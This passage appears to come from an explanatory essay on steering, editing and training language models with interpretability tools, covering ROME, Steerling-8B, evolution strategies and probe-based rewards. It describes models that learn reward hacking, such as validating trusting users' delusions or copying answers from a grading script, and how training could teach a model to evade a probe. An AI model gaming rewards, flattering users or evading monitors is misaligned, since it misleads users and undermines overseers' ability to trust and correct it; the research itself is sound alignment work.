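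| Make less formal | h − 2d | (3, 2) |
| Ablate formality | h − 4d | (3, 0) |
| Set formality to 1 | h − 4d + 1d | (3, 1) |

If a token's formality is already 0, subtracting 2d gives −2 and pushes the model towards casual writing, while ablation changes nothing. After ablation every token has the same formality, so the next layer can't use d to tell formal text from casual text. A developer can also cap a concept by applying the last operation only to tokens that exceed the limit.

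Changing one concept often unintentionally changes others. If politeness has the direction (0.6, 0.8), its reading for the original token is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Adding 2d for formality raises this reading to 6.6, and ablating formality lowers it to 1.8. The two directions have an inner product of 0.8, so any change in formality changes politeness by 0.8 times as much. Changing formality would leave politeness unchanged only if the two directions were at right angles.

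### Writing ablation into the weights

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so if a developer ablates formality after one layer, a later layer can put it back. To prevent this, the developer can change every weight matrix W that writes to the total:

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged, and ddᵀ keeps only the part of a list that lies along d. For d = (0, 1), multiplying by I − ddᵀ sets the second row of W to zero. If W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), the input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 4). The new matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), so the same input gives (3, 0), the same result as ablating the activations.

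The developer must also edit the matrix that converts tokens into activations, and any constants the layers add, in the same way. The model then writes nothing along d and runs at its usual speed. Nobody can recover the deleted row from W′, so the developer should keep a copy of the original weights. Steering is easier to build in, because adding av at a layer is the same as adding it to that layer's constants.

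### Editing a stored fact

A steering direction for a trait such as formality can be applied to any text, but to change a single fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, a developer has to find where the model retrieves that fact.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. They gave it 1,000 factual statements to complete, then scrambled the name of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. With the name still scrambled, they restored the original activations at one layer and one token at a time. Restoring them in layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the feedforward modules, which process each token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that these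 modules retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

They treated one matrix in such a module as a store of keys and values. The key k is the matrix's input, which identifies the subject, and the value v is its output, which carries what the model knows about the subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), looks for a new matrix that satisfies W′k = v for the new fact and changes the outputs for all other keys as little as possible, measured by squared error. The solution is a formula:

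W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the gap between the desired output and the current one. C records how strongly the other keys use each input, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The change has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

Suppose the matrix has two inputs and one output, with W = (2, 1). The subject's key is (1, 1), so the output is 3, and the new fact requires 8. The matrix also serves five other keys, four equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1). C therefore has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which makes C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25:

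change = 5 × (0.25, 1) ÷ 1.25 = (1, 4)

The new matrix is (3, 5), and it gives 8 for the subject. The outputs for the four common keys are each off by 1 and the output for the rare key is off by 4, so the total squared error is 20. Splitting the change equally between the inputs would also give 8, but with a squared error of 31.25.

To find the key, Meng and colleagues placed short random texts before the subject's name, recorded the matrix's input at the end of the name and averaged the results. They had no formula for the value, v, so ROME finds it by gradient descent, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains. This step keeps the weights fixed and adjusts v until the model gives the new answer when v is inserted as the module's output. A second term in the loss limits changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the edited model places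 the Space Needle in Paris but still describes it as a tower.

ROME still counts as a method without gradient training, but few methods avoid gradients entirely. Developers usually fit probes and SAEs by gradient descent too. Steering or ablating with a difference of means is an exception because it only requires running the model and averaging its activations, although gradient descent produced the model itself.

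On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the required answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before the edits. Making many edits in a row is harder. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a review, reports that the original ROME could make a model collapse when researchers edited one fact after another. A corrected version, r-ROME, fixed the collapse, but the model still slowly gets worse at unrelated language tasks as the edits add up. The review concludes that a model's weights can absorb only a limited number of edits. This is what we would expect from the formula, because a single edit in the example left a squared error of 20 on the other keys, and each later edit would add its own error.

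A single edit can also leave the model inconsistent. The constraint W′k = v covers only the edited fact about the Space Needle, so the model may not answer "France" when asked which country the tower is in. The review lists a study of these ripple effects as one of the three central papers on editing.

In 2026, some researchers edited activations instead, including Perales Valdes and Garg, who edited those for the goal words in a robot's instructions. Such edits can't accumulate in the weights, but the developer has to apply them on every run. Other researchers train models so that people can control them by hand later.

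### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, trained an 8-billion-weight language model called Steerling-8B to make its predictions through labelled concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how. The company first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, then used another model to mark which of them appeared in each passage of over a trillion tokens of training text. Just before Steerling's output layer, a concept module rebuilds the activations as a sum:

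activations = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own direction, and the module adds that direction in proportion to how active the concept is. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each candidate token's score is exactly the sum of one contribution per concept, plus the remainder. If formality contributes 4 of the 5.5 points in the score for "Dear", setting formality to zero in the module lowers the score to 1.5.

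In the model before instruction tuning, the concepts account for about 88% of these scores. That figure includes concepts the model formed without human labels, so the share that people can read is smaller. A labelled concept can also encode more than its label describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that might also encode gender. The arithmetic would still be exact, but a person who suppressed "sports" would change more than they intended.

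To promote a concept, Steerling adds its direction to the activations from a chosen layer onward. The same strength affects some concepts much more than others, so Madsen and colleagues set each concept's strength by dividing a fixed target by the largest effect its direction has on any token's score. To suppress a concept, they subtract its direction and also lower the scores of tokens that the concept makes more likely. They first tried subtracting the concept's contribution from every token's score, but this raised the scores of tokens with negative contributions. When they suppressed academic publishing this way, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only positive contributions from the scores.

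Steering worked poorly even with the concepts built into the model. After the model was pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens, Madsen and colleagues steered it towards 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model grade the resulting texts. Steering produced the concepts more strongly than describing them in the prompt did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts didn't become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute these problems to training the model without added directions.

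They therefore added four short steering phases to the next stage of training. In these phases they injected a concept's direction and trained the model to activate the concept and to favour words that express it. The scores in the table run from 0 to 2, and the harmonic mean is high only if both scores are high.

| Model and method | Concept | Writing quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
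| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 10 billion more tokens without steering phases, steered | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 10 billion more tokens with steering phases, steered | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Full 150 billion more tokens with steering phases, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The two runs of 10 billion tokens differ only in the steering phases, which mainly improved the writing. Much of the stronger expression of the concepts came from ordinary training. After the full run, the steered model did about as well as the pretrained model had done with a prompt.

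The loss in capability was moderate. Steerling averaged 51.6% across seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in data and design. Madsen and colleagues tested this effect more directly by training smaller models with and without the concept module. They found a small penalty that did not grow with scale.

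Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies the method to harmful requests. The company suppressed the concepts active in harmful answers and copied the pattern of concepts behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%, which Guide Labs says is better than fine-tuning a different model on 10,000 examples. The copied pattern would presumably make the model refuse harmless requests too, so developers would need a reliable way to decide when to use it. Guide Labs says that the approach's success depends on the quality of the concepts, and that stress-testing has only begun.

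### Features that disturb each other less

The overlap between formality and politeness also affects SAE features, and researchers can reduce it by training. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, worked out how much damage it does. If someone changes a feature by an amount δ, the limit they derived on the unwanted change in the model's output grows with this quantity:

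δ² × the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all other features

The overlap is the inner product of the two directions. If formality changes by 2 and its overlap with politeness is 0.8, politeness contributes (2 × 0.8)² = 2.56. With an overlap of 0.1, it contributes 0.04.

Miller and colleagues took an existing SAE with 65,536 features and trained it further with a penalty on these overlaps. They then froze the feature directions and inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, so that everything computed in the first half had to pass through it. They fine-tuned the model around the SAE on mathematics problems. The features can't all be at right angles, because Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 activations per token and a space can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions. With this many features, the typical overlap can't fall below about 0.02.

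To test the result, the researchers found 12 features for men's first names and used them in 30 word problems. Whenever the original name's feature activated, they switched it off and added another name's feature. Across all 3,960 combinations, the model used the new name 62.2% of the time without the overlap penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. Its accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. In one case, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums. The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year.

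The evidence that other features were disturbed less is weaker. With the strongest penalty, 77.3% of the original answer's tokens reappeared in the same order after the swap, compared with 76.3% without a penalty. Two milder penalties did worse than no penalty by this measure. The test was also easy, because the name in a word problem doesn't affect the answer. Changing a quantity instead would test whether the rest of the reasoning adapts correctly.

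In both projects, gradient descent first prepares the model, and then people make the final change by hand. Similarly, Shih and colleagues trained a register into a model so that they could edit a value inside it.

### Learning by rewriting the prompt

Steering and editing need someone to decide what to change. Prompt optimisation, which a commenter on Byrnes's post recommended, instead learns from reward by rewriting the model's instructions, without changing its weights.

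Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether people can find reward hacking by reading such instructions. They used an optimiser called GEPA, which involves two language models. The executor does the tasks, and the optimiser writes the executor's system prompt, the standing instructions that it receives before each task. GEPA repeats four steps:

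1. Run the executor on a small batch of tasks and score its answers.
2. Show the optimiser the prompt, the answers and the rewards, and ask for a better prompt.
3. Try the new prompt on the same batch, and if the average reward rises, test it on separate tasks and add it to a pool.
4. Pick the next prompt to revise from those in the pool that score best on at least one of the separate tasks.

Keeping several prompts makes it less likely that an early success will keep the search from finding better ones. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the separate tasks.

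Biddulph and Carroll built three sets of tasks with faulty rewards. The first used multiple-choice questions, half of which had a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured the hinted answer. The second rewarded the model for agreeing with users' delusions, but only if the users' past conversations showed that they trusted AI uncritically. In the third, the model built chains of words and had to criticise its own work, but admitting a flaw could lower its score.

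The prompts that led to frequent hacking usually described the hack. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a post about an earlier version of the research, reproduces one optimised prompt for the delusion task. The prompt divides users into skeptics and believers, lists the signs of each, and tells the model to debunk the skeptics' suspicions and validate the believers'. Models that learned the same tasks by reinforcement learning explained their hacks less consistently in their chains of thought. In the delusion task, they very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to trust.

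Two choices in the experiment favour prompts. Biddulph and Carroll picked hacks that need no step-by-step reasoning, because chains of thought are least informative there. They expect prompts to have no such advantage for complicated exploits in code, which models usually have to reason through. In most runs they also told the optimiser to look for hacks, since the models they used seemed reluctant to suggest them. They report that prompts still appeared easier to monitor without that instruction.

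People can also edit the resulting prompts, whereas reinforcement learning gives a developer no comparable text to edit. Biddulph and Carroll had another language model delete the parts of each prompt that described the hack. The faulty reward and hacking then decreased, and performance on the intended task improved.

Some hacking remained after the deletions. In the delusion task, a leftover instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still led the model to support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. With the hinted questions, calling the model a logic engine that interacts with a grading script made it copy answers from the script more often. A careful reader might spot such phrases, but they show that the effects of a prompt written in plain English can still be hard to see. A prompt also need not mention a hack that the model already uses without being told, as in an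 early version of the word chain task, where the model rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt said.

The evidence on how well prompt optimisation learns is mixed. *GEPA* (2025), the paper that introduced the optimiser, reports that it beat GRPO by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. Biddulph and Carroll found that no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning in two of their three sets of tasks, though reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the executor. One possible reason for the difference is that Biddulph and Carroll ran reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, whereas GRPO ran for 24,000 rollouts in the GEPA paper. A single prompt can also hold only a limited amount of information.

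Developers who need the extra performance from reinforcement learning could still use prompts to find out what it taught a model. Biddulph and Carroll gave the prompt optimiser sample answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and it wrote some of that model's strategies into a prompt. A reader of *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* suggested comparing the trained model's activations with the prompted model's, then using an SAE to describe what the prompt had missed.

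The same reader argued that this kind of learning makes Mowshowitz's forbidden technique acceptable. A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues that the process favours clear instructions because the executor has to understand the prompt, and that nothing rewards hiding the prompt's contents because nobody judges them until the run is over. The argument holds for a single run. If developers repeatedly delete the hack and resume optimising from the edited prompt, they will select for prompts that cause hacking in ways their deletions miss. The commenter's version never resumes from an edited prompt, but restarting until a prompt looks acceptable would apply a little of the same selection pressure.

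### Cost, reversibility and side effects

All these changes take little compute compared with training. Steering one layer of the 1.48-billion-weight model described earlier takes 2,048 additions per token, while running the model takes more than a billion multiplications per token. Prompt optimisation takes more compute than steering, because the executor has to attempt many tasks, but it needs no backpropagation.

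Steering and edits are also easy to undo. A developer can stop adding a direction or restore an old prompt. ROME changes a matrix with about 10 million entries in GPT-2 XL, but because the change has rank one, the developer can store the change as two lists with 8,000 numbers in total and subtract it later. Retraining a model to remove something it learned is much less certain to work.

These methods also don't train the model against the tool that reads it. Ablating formality, for example, doesn't reward the model for a low formality reading, so it doesn't push the model to represent formality in some other way. This advantage is weaker for models trained with gradient descent to be controllable. While Steerling trains, the language-modelling loss can push extra information into the labelled concepts, so a concept labelled "sports" could come to encode gender too. Madsen and colleagues reduced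 this by feeding the correct labels forward for part of the training.

The main weakness these methods share is that the same change can work well in one case and badly in another. *Towards unifying interpretability and control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) compared interventions that used SAEs, probes and two kinds of lens, which translate a middle layer's activations into words. Success varied between features and between models, and the lenses did best on simple, concrete changes. The interventions often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting the model. Steerling showed the same trade-off two years later. Steering it before the extra training phases produced more of the concept but worse writing.

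One difficulty is choosing the steering strength, because a feature has no natural "on" value. Miller and colleagues tried values from 10 to 500 before settling on 200. A value that is too low has no effect, while one that is too high can push the activations far from any that the later layers received in training. A value that suits one prompt may also be wrong for another, since steering adds the same amount whether or not a token is already formal.

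A developer who wants formal writing would usually do better to ask the model for it. Steering is more useful when a written instruction is unreliable, for example because a user can tell the model to ignore it. A user with access only to the chat can't remove a direction that the developer adds to the activations, though a cleverly worded request may still elicit the unwanted behaviour through other features.

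## The case that control methods must work with gradient descent

Steering and editing change a model whose training has stopped, but developers usually resume training. Several researchers conclude that a useful control method has to work with gradient descent. They argue that reading a model is easier than rewiring it, that later training undoes fixed changes, and that no other method is as good as backpropagation at finding which weights to change. They also argue that hand-built methods tend to lose to methods that use more computation, and that developers are reluctant to alter their training systems. These arguments support different senses of "gradient-compatible", which can mean that gradients pass through the interpretability tool, that the tool's score can serve as a reward, or that an intervention's effect survives later training.

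### Reading is easier than rewiring

A probe can detect reward hacking using a single direction in the model's activations that tracks it, but a developer would have to know which weights produce the behaviour to remove it by hand. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* predicts that reward hacking will be spread all over the model. Gradient descent turns a score into a change for every weight, so developers don't have to understand the mechanism first. The post adds that editing the weights directly would be great if interpretability became good enough, so its argument is about what researchers can do now.

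Experiments partly support this argument. Arghal, Chen and colleagues found that a language model's goal was easier to read than to change, but Bush, Chung and colleagues could redirect their Sokoban network using the directions their probe had learned. How much harder a property is to change than to read therefore depends on the model and the property.

The argument also doesn't apply to steering, which needs only the same direction as a probe. Developers who can't trace a behaviour through the weights will also struggle to check what gradient descent changed. At most, the difficulty of surgery is a reason to use a tool's score as a reward, not to send gradients through the tool, which the post predicts will fail.

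### Later training can undo a fixed change

A network with two weights shows how a model can learn something that a developer has tried to block. Its output is y = w₁ + w₂, and both weights start at 0. The correct output is 1, and the loss is (1 − y)² ÷ 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, each gradient step adds 0.5 × (1 − y) to each weight. If nobody interferes, both weights rise to 0.5 in one step and the output is correct.

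Suppose a developer doesn't want the network to learn this answer and holds w₁ at 0.

| Step | Error before the step | Added to w₂ | w₂ and output after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

After ten steps the output is 0.999. The block slows learning but doesn't prevent it, and a developer who checked only w₁ would think the network had learned nothing.

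Deleting a concept's direction from the gradient is the same kind of block, but a language model has billions of other weights that can encode the concept instead. Goodfire therefore expects the pirate directions to come back in another form, provided the data implies that the model needs the concept.

That condition also determines whether an edit lasts. Suppose the network has finished training with both weights at 0.5, and the developer then sets w₁ to 0, which lowers the output to 0.5. One more step on the same example adds 0.25 to each weight and restores the output to 1. The edit stays if later training uses only examples that don't involve these weights. Similarly, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might still do so after more training on mathematics, but stop after training on data that includes travel guides.

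How much the network learns through the detour also depends on how much the detour interferes with other tasks. If w₂ also affects a second, equally important task, for which its best value is 0, the total loss is lowest at w₂ = 0.5 and the network learns only half of the blocked lesson. A forum post, *training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to*, applies similar reasoning to probes, arguing that the harm depends on how far a model can disguise a feature without damaging its own thinking, and on how strongly training favours having the feature.

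Developers can also remove the pressure to learn something instead of blocking the learning. If the developer adds 1 to the network's output during training, the error is 0 and neither weight changes. When the developer stops adding it, the output returns to 0. Adding a trait's direction to a model's activations during training relies on the same arithmetic. Goodfire calls the general principle "not fighting backprop" and reports ways of modifying gradient flow that its models have not so far learned to bypass.

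All of this concerns whether an intervention's effect survives, which does not depend on whether gradients can pass through the tool or whether the tool's score can serve as a reward.

### Backpropagation compared with random trials

Backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes with each weight, for all the weights in one backward pass. Testing the weights one at a time would take 1.48 billion extra runs for the small model described earlier. Hand edits take little compute, but each has a narrow effect. ROME needs a separate calculation for each fact, and developers have no formula for the weights that would make a model better at mathematics.

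The best argument for letting gradients pass through an interpretability tool is that backpropagation then computes how every weight affects the tool's reading. The same argument supports using the tool's score as a reward, since backpropagation still computes how to make the rewarded text more likely.

Evolution strategies (ES) train a model without backpropagation. As *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes them, a developer makes several copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and merges the noise in proportion to the rewards. The table applies this to the two-weight network, with noise of 0.1 and the negative of the loss as the reward.

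| Noise on w₁ | Noise on w₂ | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 | −0.32 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.72 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.50 |

For w₁, the copies with positive noise have a total reward of −0.82 and those with negative noise −1.22, a difference of 0.4. Dividing this by the number of copies and by the size of the noise gives 1, which is exactly the rate at which the reward rises with w₁, as computed by backpropagation. The result for w₂ is the same.

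With billions of weights and few copies, the estimate should be extremely noisy, and researchers long assumed that the method would not scale. Earlier experiments used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 copies to train models with up to 8 billion weights. They tested the models on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. ES raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with 21 for GRPO.

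Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested two of the same models and got a different result. The table shows the percentage of Countdown problems solved in each study. The 2025 GRPO figures use the better of two settings.

| Model | ES, 2025 | GRPO, 2025 | ES, 2026 | GRPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
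| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

GRPO did far better in the later study than in the one by Qiu and colleagues, even though they had tuned it separately for each model. So much of ES's original lead on these two models probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. On three other sets of mathematics problems, Abdi and colleagues found the methods within about four points of each other, with GRPO usually ahead.

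ES seems to have an advantage when a model can try a problem many times. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared ES with GRPO using the same amount of computation. GRPO produced the larger gain in the accuracy of a single answer, while ES produced the larger gain in the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 answers was right. After training on easy problems, GRPO models did worse than the untrained models at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, also found that ES did better with repeated attempts, in models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

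All these experiments started from models already trained by gradient descent. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) tested both fine-tuning and training from scratch, using a version of ES whose noise takes less computation. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%.

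Training from scratch took much more compute. A small language model trained with over a million noisy copies per step predicted text slightly better than a model of similar size trained by backpropagation, but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because the two models also had different designs. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that standard evolution strategies often need substantial GPU time even for fine-tuning. Backpropagation therefore still has a large advantage for training from scratch, though it is no longer clearly better for fine-tuning.

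### What evolution strategies do to the rest of the model

ES also changes the weights far more than GRPO does. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn. They measured the size of the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. If the weights mostly wander at random, theory predicts:

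size² = (learning rate)² × number of weights × steps ÷ copies

With a learning rate of 0.00075 and 30 copies, the formula gives a weight change of size about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0. The changes from GRPO had sizes of 1.0 and 1.8 at the same steps. Nearly all the movement under ES was therefore accumulated noise, though it comes to only about 0.003 per weight across 4 billion weights.

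Researchers disagree about whether this noise does harm. After the four tasks, the ES model had lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues found that an earlier ability fell by about 10% under ES and attributed this to the large weight changes. Ba and colleagues instead attribute it to overfitting on small training sets, because they found that a small share of larger weight changes produced the gains and the rest had little effect. Abdi and colleagues used only 200 training examples, which fits that explanation.

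A control method still faces training pressure under ES. With w₁ blocked, ES would raise w₂, just as gradient descent does. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the average ES update approaches the ordinary gradient if the noise is small enough for the size of the model. Practical runs may use more noise than the proof allows, so their average update could be further from the gradient.

A probe might be easier to defeat under ES than under ordinary reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the rollouts in a group come from the same weights, so the reward can't favour one set of activations over another for the same text. In ES, every copy has different weights. If the reward includes a probe on each copy's own activations, a copy can score better because its activations happen to avoid the probe, even when its text is identical to another copy's. The training would then resemble backpropagation through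 the probe. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model would prevent this.

Qiu and colleagues see the same property as an opportunity to use ES to train models on internal behaviour, such as how confident they are. They argue that reinforcement learning can't do this because sampling different outputs leaves the internal representations unchanged. They also found less reward hacking with ES. When they rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for short answers, GRPO sometimes taught it to write nonsense symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to its original behaviour, while ES did not, even with no penalty. They suggest that ES rewards a whole neighbourhood of similar models, so a trick that works only for one precise setting of the weights scores badly. Some ways of evading a probe might score badly for the same reason, but the experiment tested only one simple task.

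Because ES needs only a score, it can use measurements that gradients can't pass through. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains a model on the relation between its answer to a question and its answer to a separate question about what it knows. According to the paper, standard backpropagation can't compute a gradient across the two contexts. A developer could likewise score copies of a model with a non-differentiable interpretability tool, if the tool took little enough compute to run on every copy. So a control method can be used in training without a differentiable tool, or even backpropagation.

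### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into systems, which are then overtaken by simpler methods that use more computation. According to Goodfire's essay, the most important part is his observation that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". If the same holds for control, methods that depend on people studying features one by one will fall behind as models grow. Developers may then abandon a method that reduces capability too much or takes too long to apply to each new model.

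Goodfire says that people often mistake its plan, intentional design, for an attempt to write neural networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. It argues that the plan is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson because it applies more computation, in the form of a language model's judgement, to backpropagation itself. This argument favours control methods that enter training as a score or a change to the gradient.

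Sutton's observation is mainly about which methods produce the most capable systems, though. A control method only has to work well enough without using too much computation or losing too much capability. Steering adds almost no computation, and the loss of capability that Guide Labs measured for its built-in concepts did not grow with scale. Methods that don't use gradient descent can also benefit from more computation. ES and prompt optimisation both use it to improve performance without backpropagation, and AI systems might eventually do the tracing and editing that people now do by hand. Sutton's warning therefore applies to methods limited by human labour, whether or not they use gradients.

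### The cost of changing a training system

Nanda doubted that companies would soon train on internals, partly for engineering reasons. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he wrote that changing the highly optimised training systems of leading AI companies would be a "massive pain" and would take serious political will.

A commenter didn't see why adding a probe's score to the reward would be difficult. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". A company would have to either read the model's activations while it generated text or run the model again over the finished text. He thought a second run would be easier to build, though it might need a different configuration of the model. He still considered it rational for companies to resist the extra complexity.

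The researcher who had estimated a few days of work replied that a probe uses too little memory and computation to disturb the rest of the system. Nanda expected more trouble from retraining the probe regularly, which would add an unusual and complex operation to the middle of a training run. The researcher didn't think that would be so bad either. According to another comment, companies already add many kinds of exercises to post-training and are short of useful feedback, so they might welcome a probe's score.

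By the end, they disagreed mainly about how much risk a company would accept for an uncertain benefit. Nobody had named a technical obstacle that would stop a company from adding a probe. Nanda also doubted that a company would pay an outside supplier more than about $25 million for such a technique, since the company could rediscover it on its own. Engineering costs may delay adoption but probably won't prevent it if the gains are large.

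This drawback is a reason to use a score as a reward, which leaves backpropagation unchanged. It is a stronger reason to control the model outside training, because steering a finished model requires changes to the software that runs it but not to the training system.

### Control after training ends

Only the argument about later training describes something a control method must withstand. The others concern cost or what researchers can currently do, and they don't rule out control that begins when training ends. In the two-weight network, a developer who waits until then can set both weights to 0, and no further training step will restore the lesson. Blocking w₁ during training makes the lesson harder to remove, because all of it moves into the other weight, where the developer wasn't looking.

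A developer can also reapply a method after each round of training. Steering directions are easy to find again, so the old ones don't need to keep working after further training. A hand edit to a model's goals would be harder to repeat, because researchers don't yet know how to make such precise edits.

Waiting until training ends to control a model still has drawbacks. It does nothing about what the model does during training. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can train it further and may undo an edit, deliberately or not. Training may also no longer have a clear end. Abdi and colleagues studied ES because they want models that keep learning after release, and such a model would keep training after every edit for as long as people used it.

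## Does training on an internal signal ruin the signal?

Researchers have used a probe's score as a reward in several experiments, with very different results. In one, the probes worked equally well on the original model and the trained one. In another, most models learned to cheat despite the probe, and its readings drifted. In a third, training on the score of a nearly perfect probe made the model much worse at its task. The experiments differ in which network the probe reads, how much of the reward it supplies and what else the reward encourages.

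### Goodfire's hallucination experiment

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to teach Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights, to make fewer false claims. They collected long factual answers from the model and had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web to label each claim as supported or false. They then fitted four probes to the original model's activations.

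| Probe | What it estimates | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Which tokens make up a checkable claim | Monitoring |
| Classification | Whether the claim is false | Monitoring |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction resolves the error | Reward |
| Correction | Whether a correction resolves the error | Reward |

When the classification probe flagged a claim, the model had to decide in a separate prompt whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and then write the new text. The reward multiplied the relevant probe's score by scores for legibility and staying on topic, which the original Gemma assigned by reading the text. Because retracting is easier than correcting, the researchers also adjusted the reward to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

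The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model. Computing the rewards for the first 300 of the 360 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check the facts.

### Where the 58% came from

The finished system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. This system includes more than the trained weights. The monitoring probes watch the model as it writes, the model drafts 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the reward probes help choose the best one. If the original model made 100 false claims, 42 would remain:

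- The trained model makes 10 fewer false claims even when no probes are running.
- Inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it prevents another 35, because the model's later claims become more accurate.
- The corrections and retractions themselves resolve the other 13.

Only the first 10 points come from the weight change alone. According to Goodfire's research summary, *Features as Rewards*, inserting corrections into the untrained model's answers prevented 24.9% of hallucinations. Including the errors that the corrections fixed, the total reduction without training was about 31%.

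Gradient training therefore accounts for at most about 27 of the 58 points, and some of those may come from choosing among 32 drafts. The other 31 points, more than half of the benefit, came from using probes on a model as it ran, without changing its weights. Goodfire nevertheless presents the experiment as a demonstration of interpretability in training.

The three parts also affect one another. When the researchers kept the corrections out of the answer, the total reduction was 31%. The trained model still contributed 10 points, so the corrections must have contributed about 21 points instead of 13, presumably because more errors were left to resolve.

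The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less. With inserted corrections the number fell to 59.1, so caution may explain a little of that part of the reduction. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though the score on a test of general knowledge fell by two points. A weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results, so mistakes the probes had learned from Gemini would count as correct. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

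### How well the probes worked afterwards

The reward probes chose drafts about equally well whether they read the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's own, though this comparison used one training run. The monitoring probes, which never contributed to the reward, still worked on the trained model. When the system inserted corrections, 85% of the claims the monitoring probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all hallucinations. The system corrected 22% of the caught hallucinations, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest, so it resolved about a third of all hallucinations (0.56 × 0.58 ≈ 0.32).

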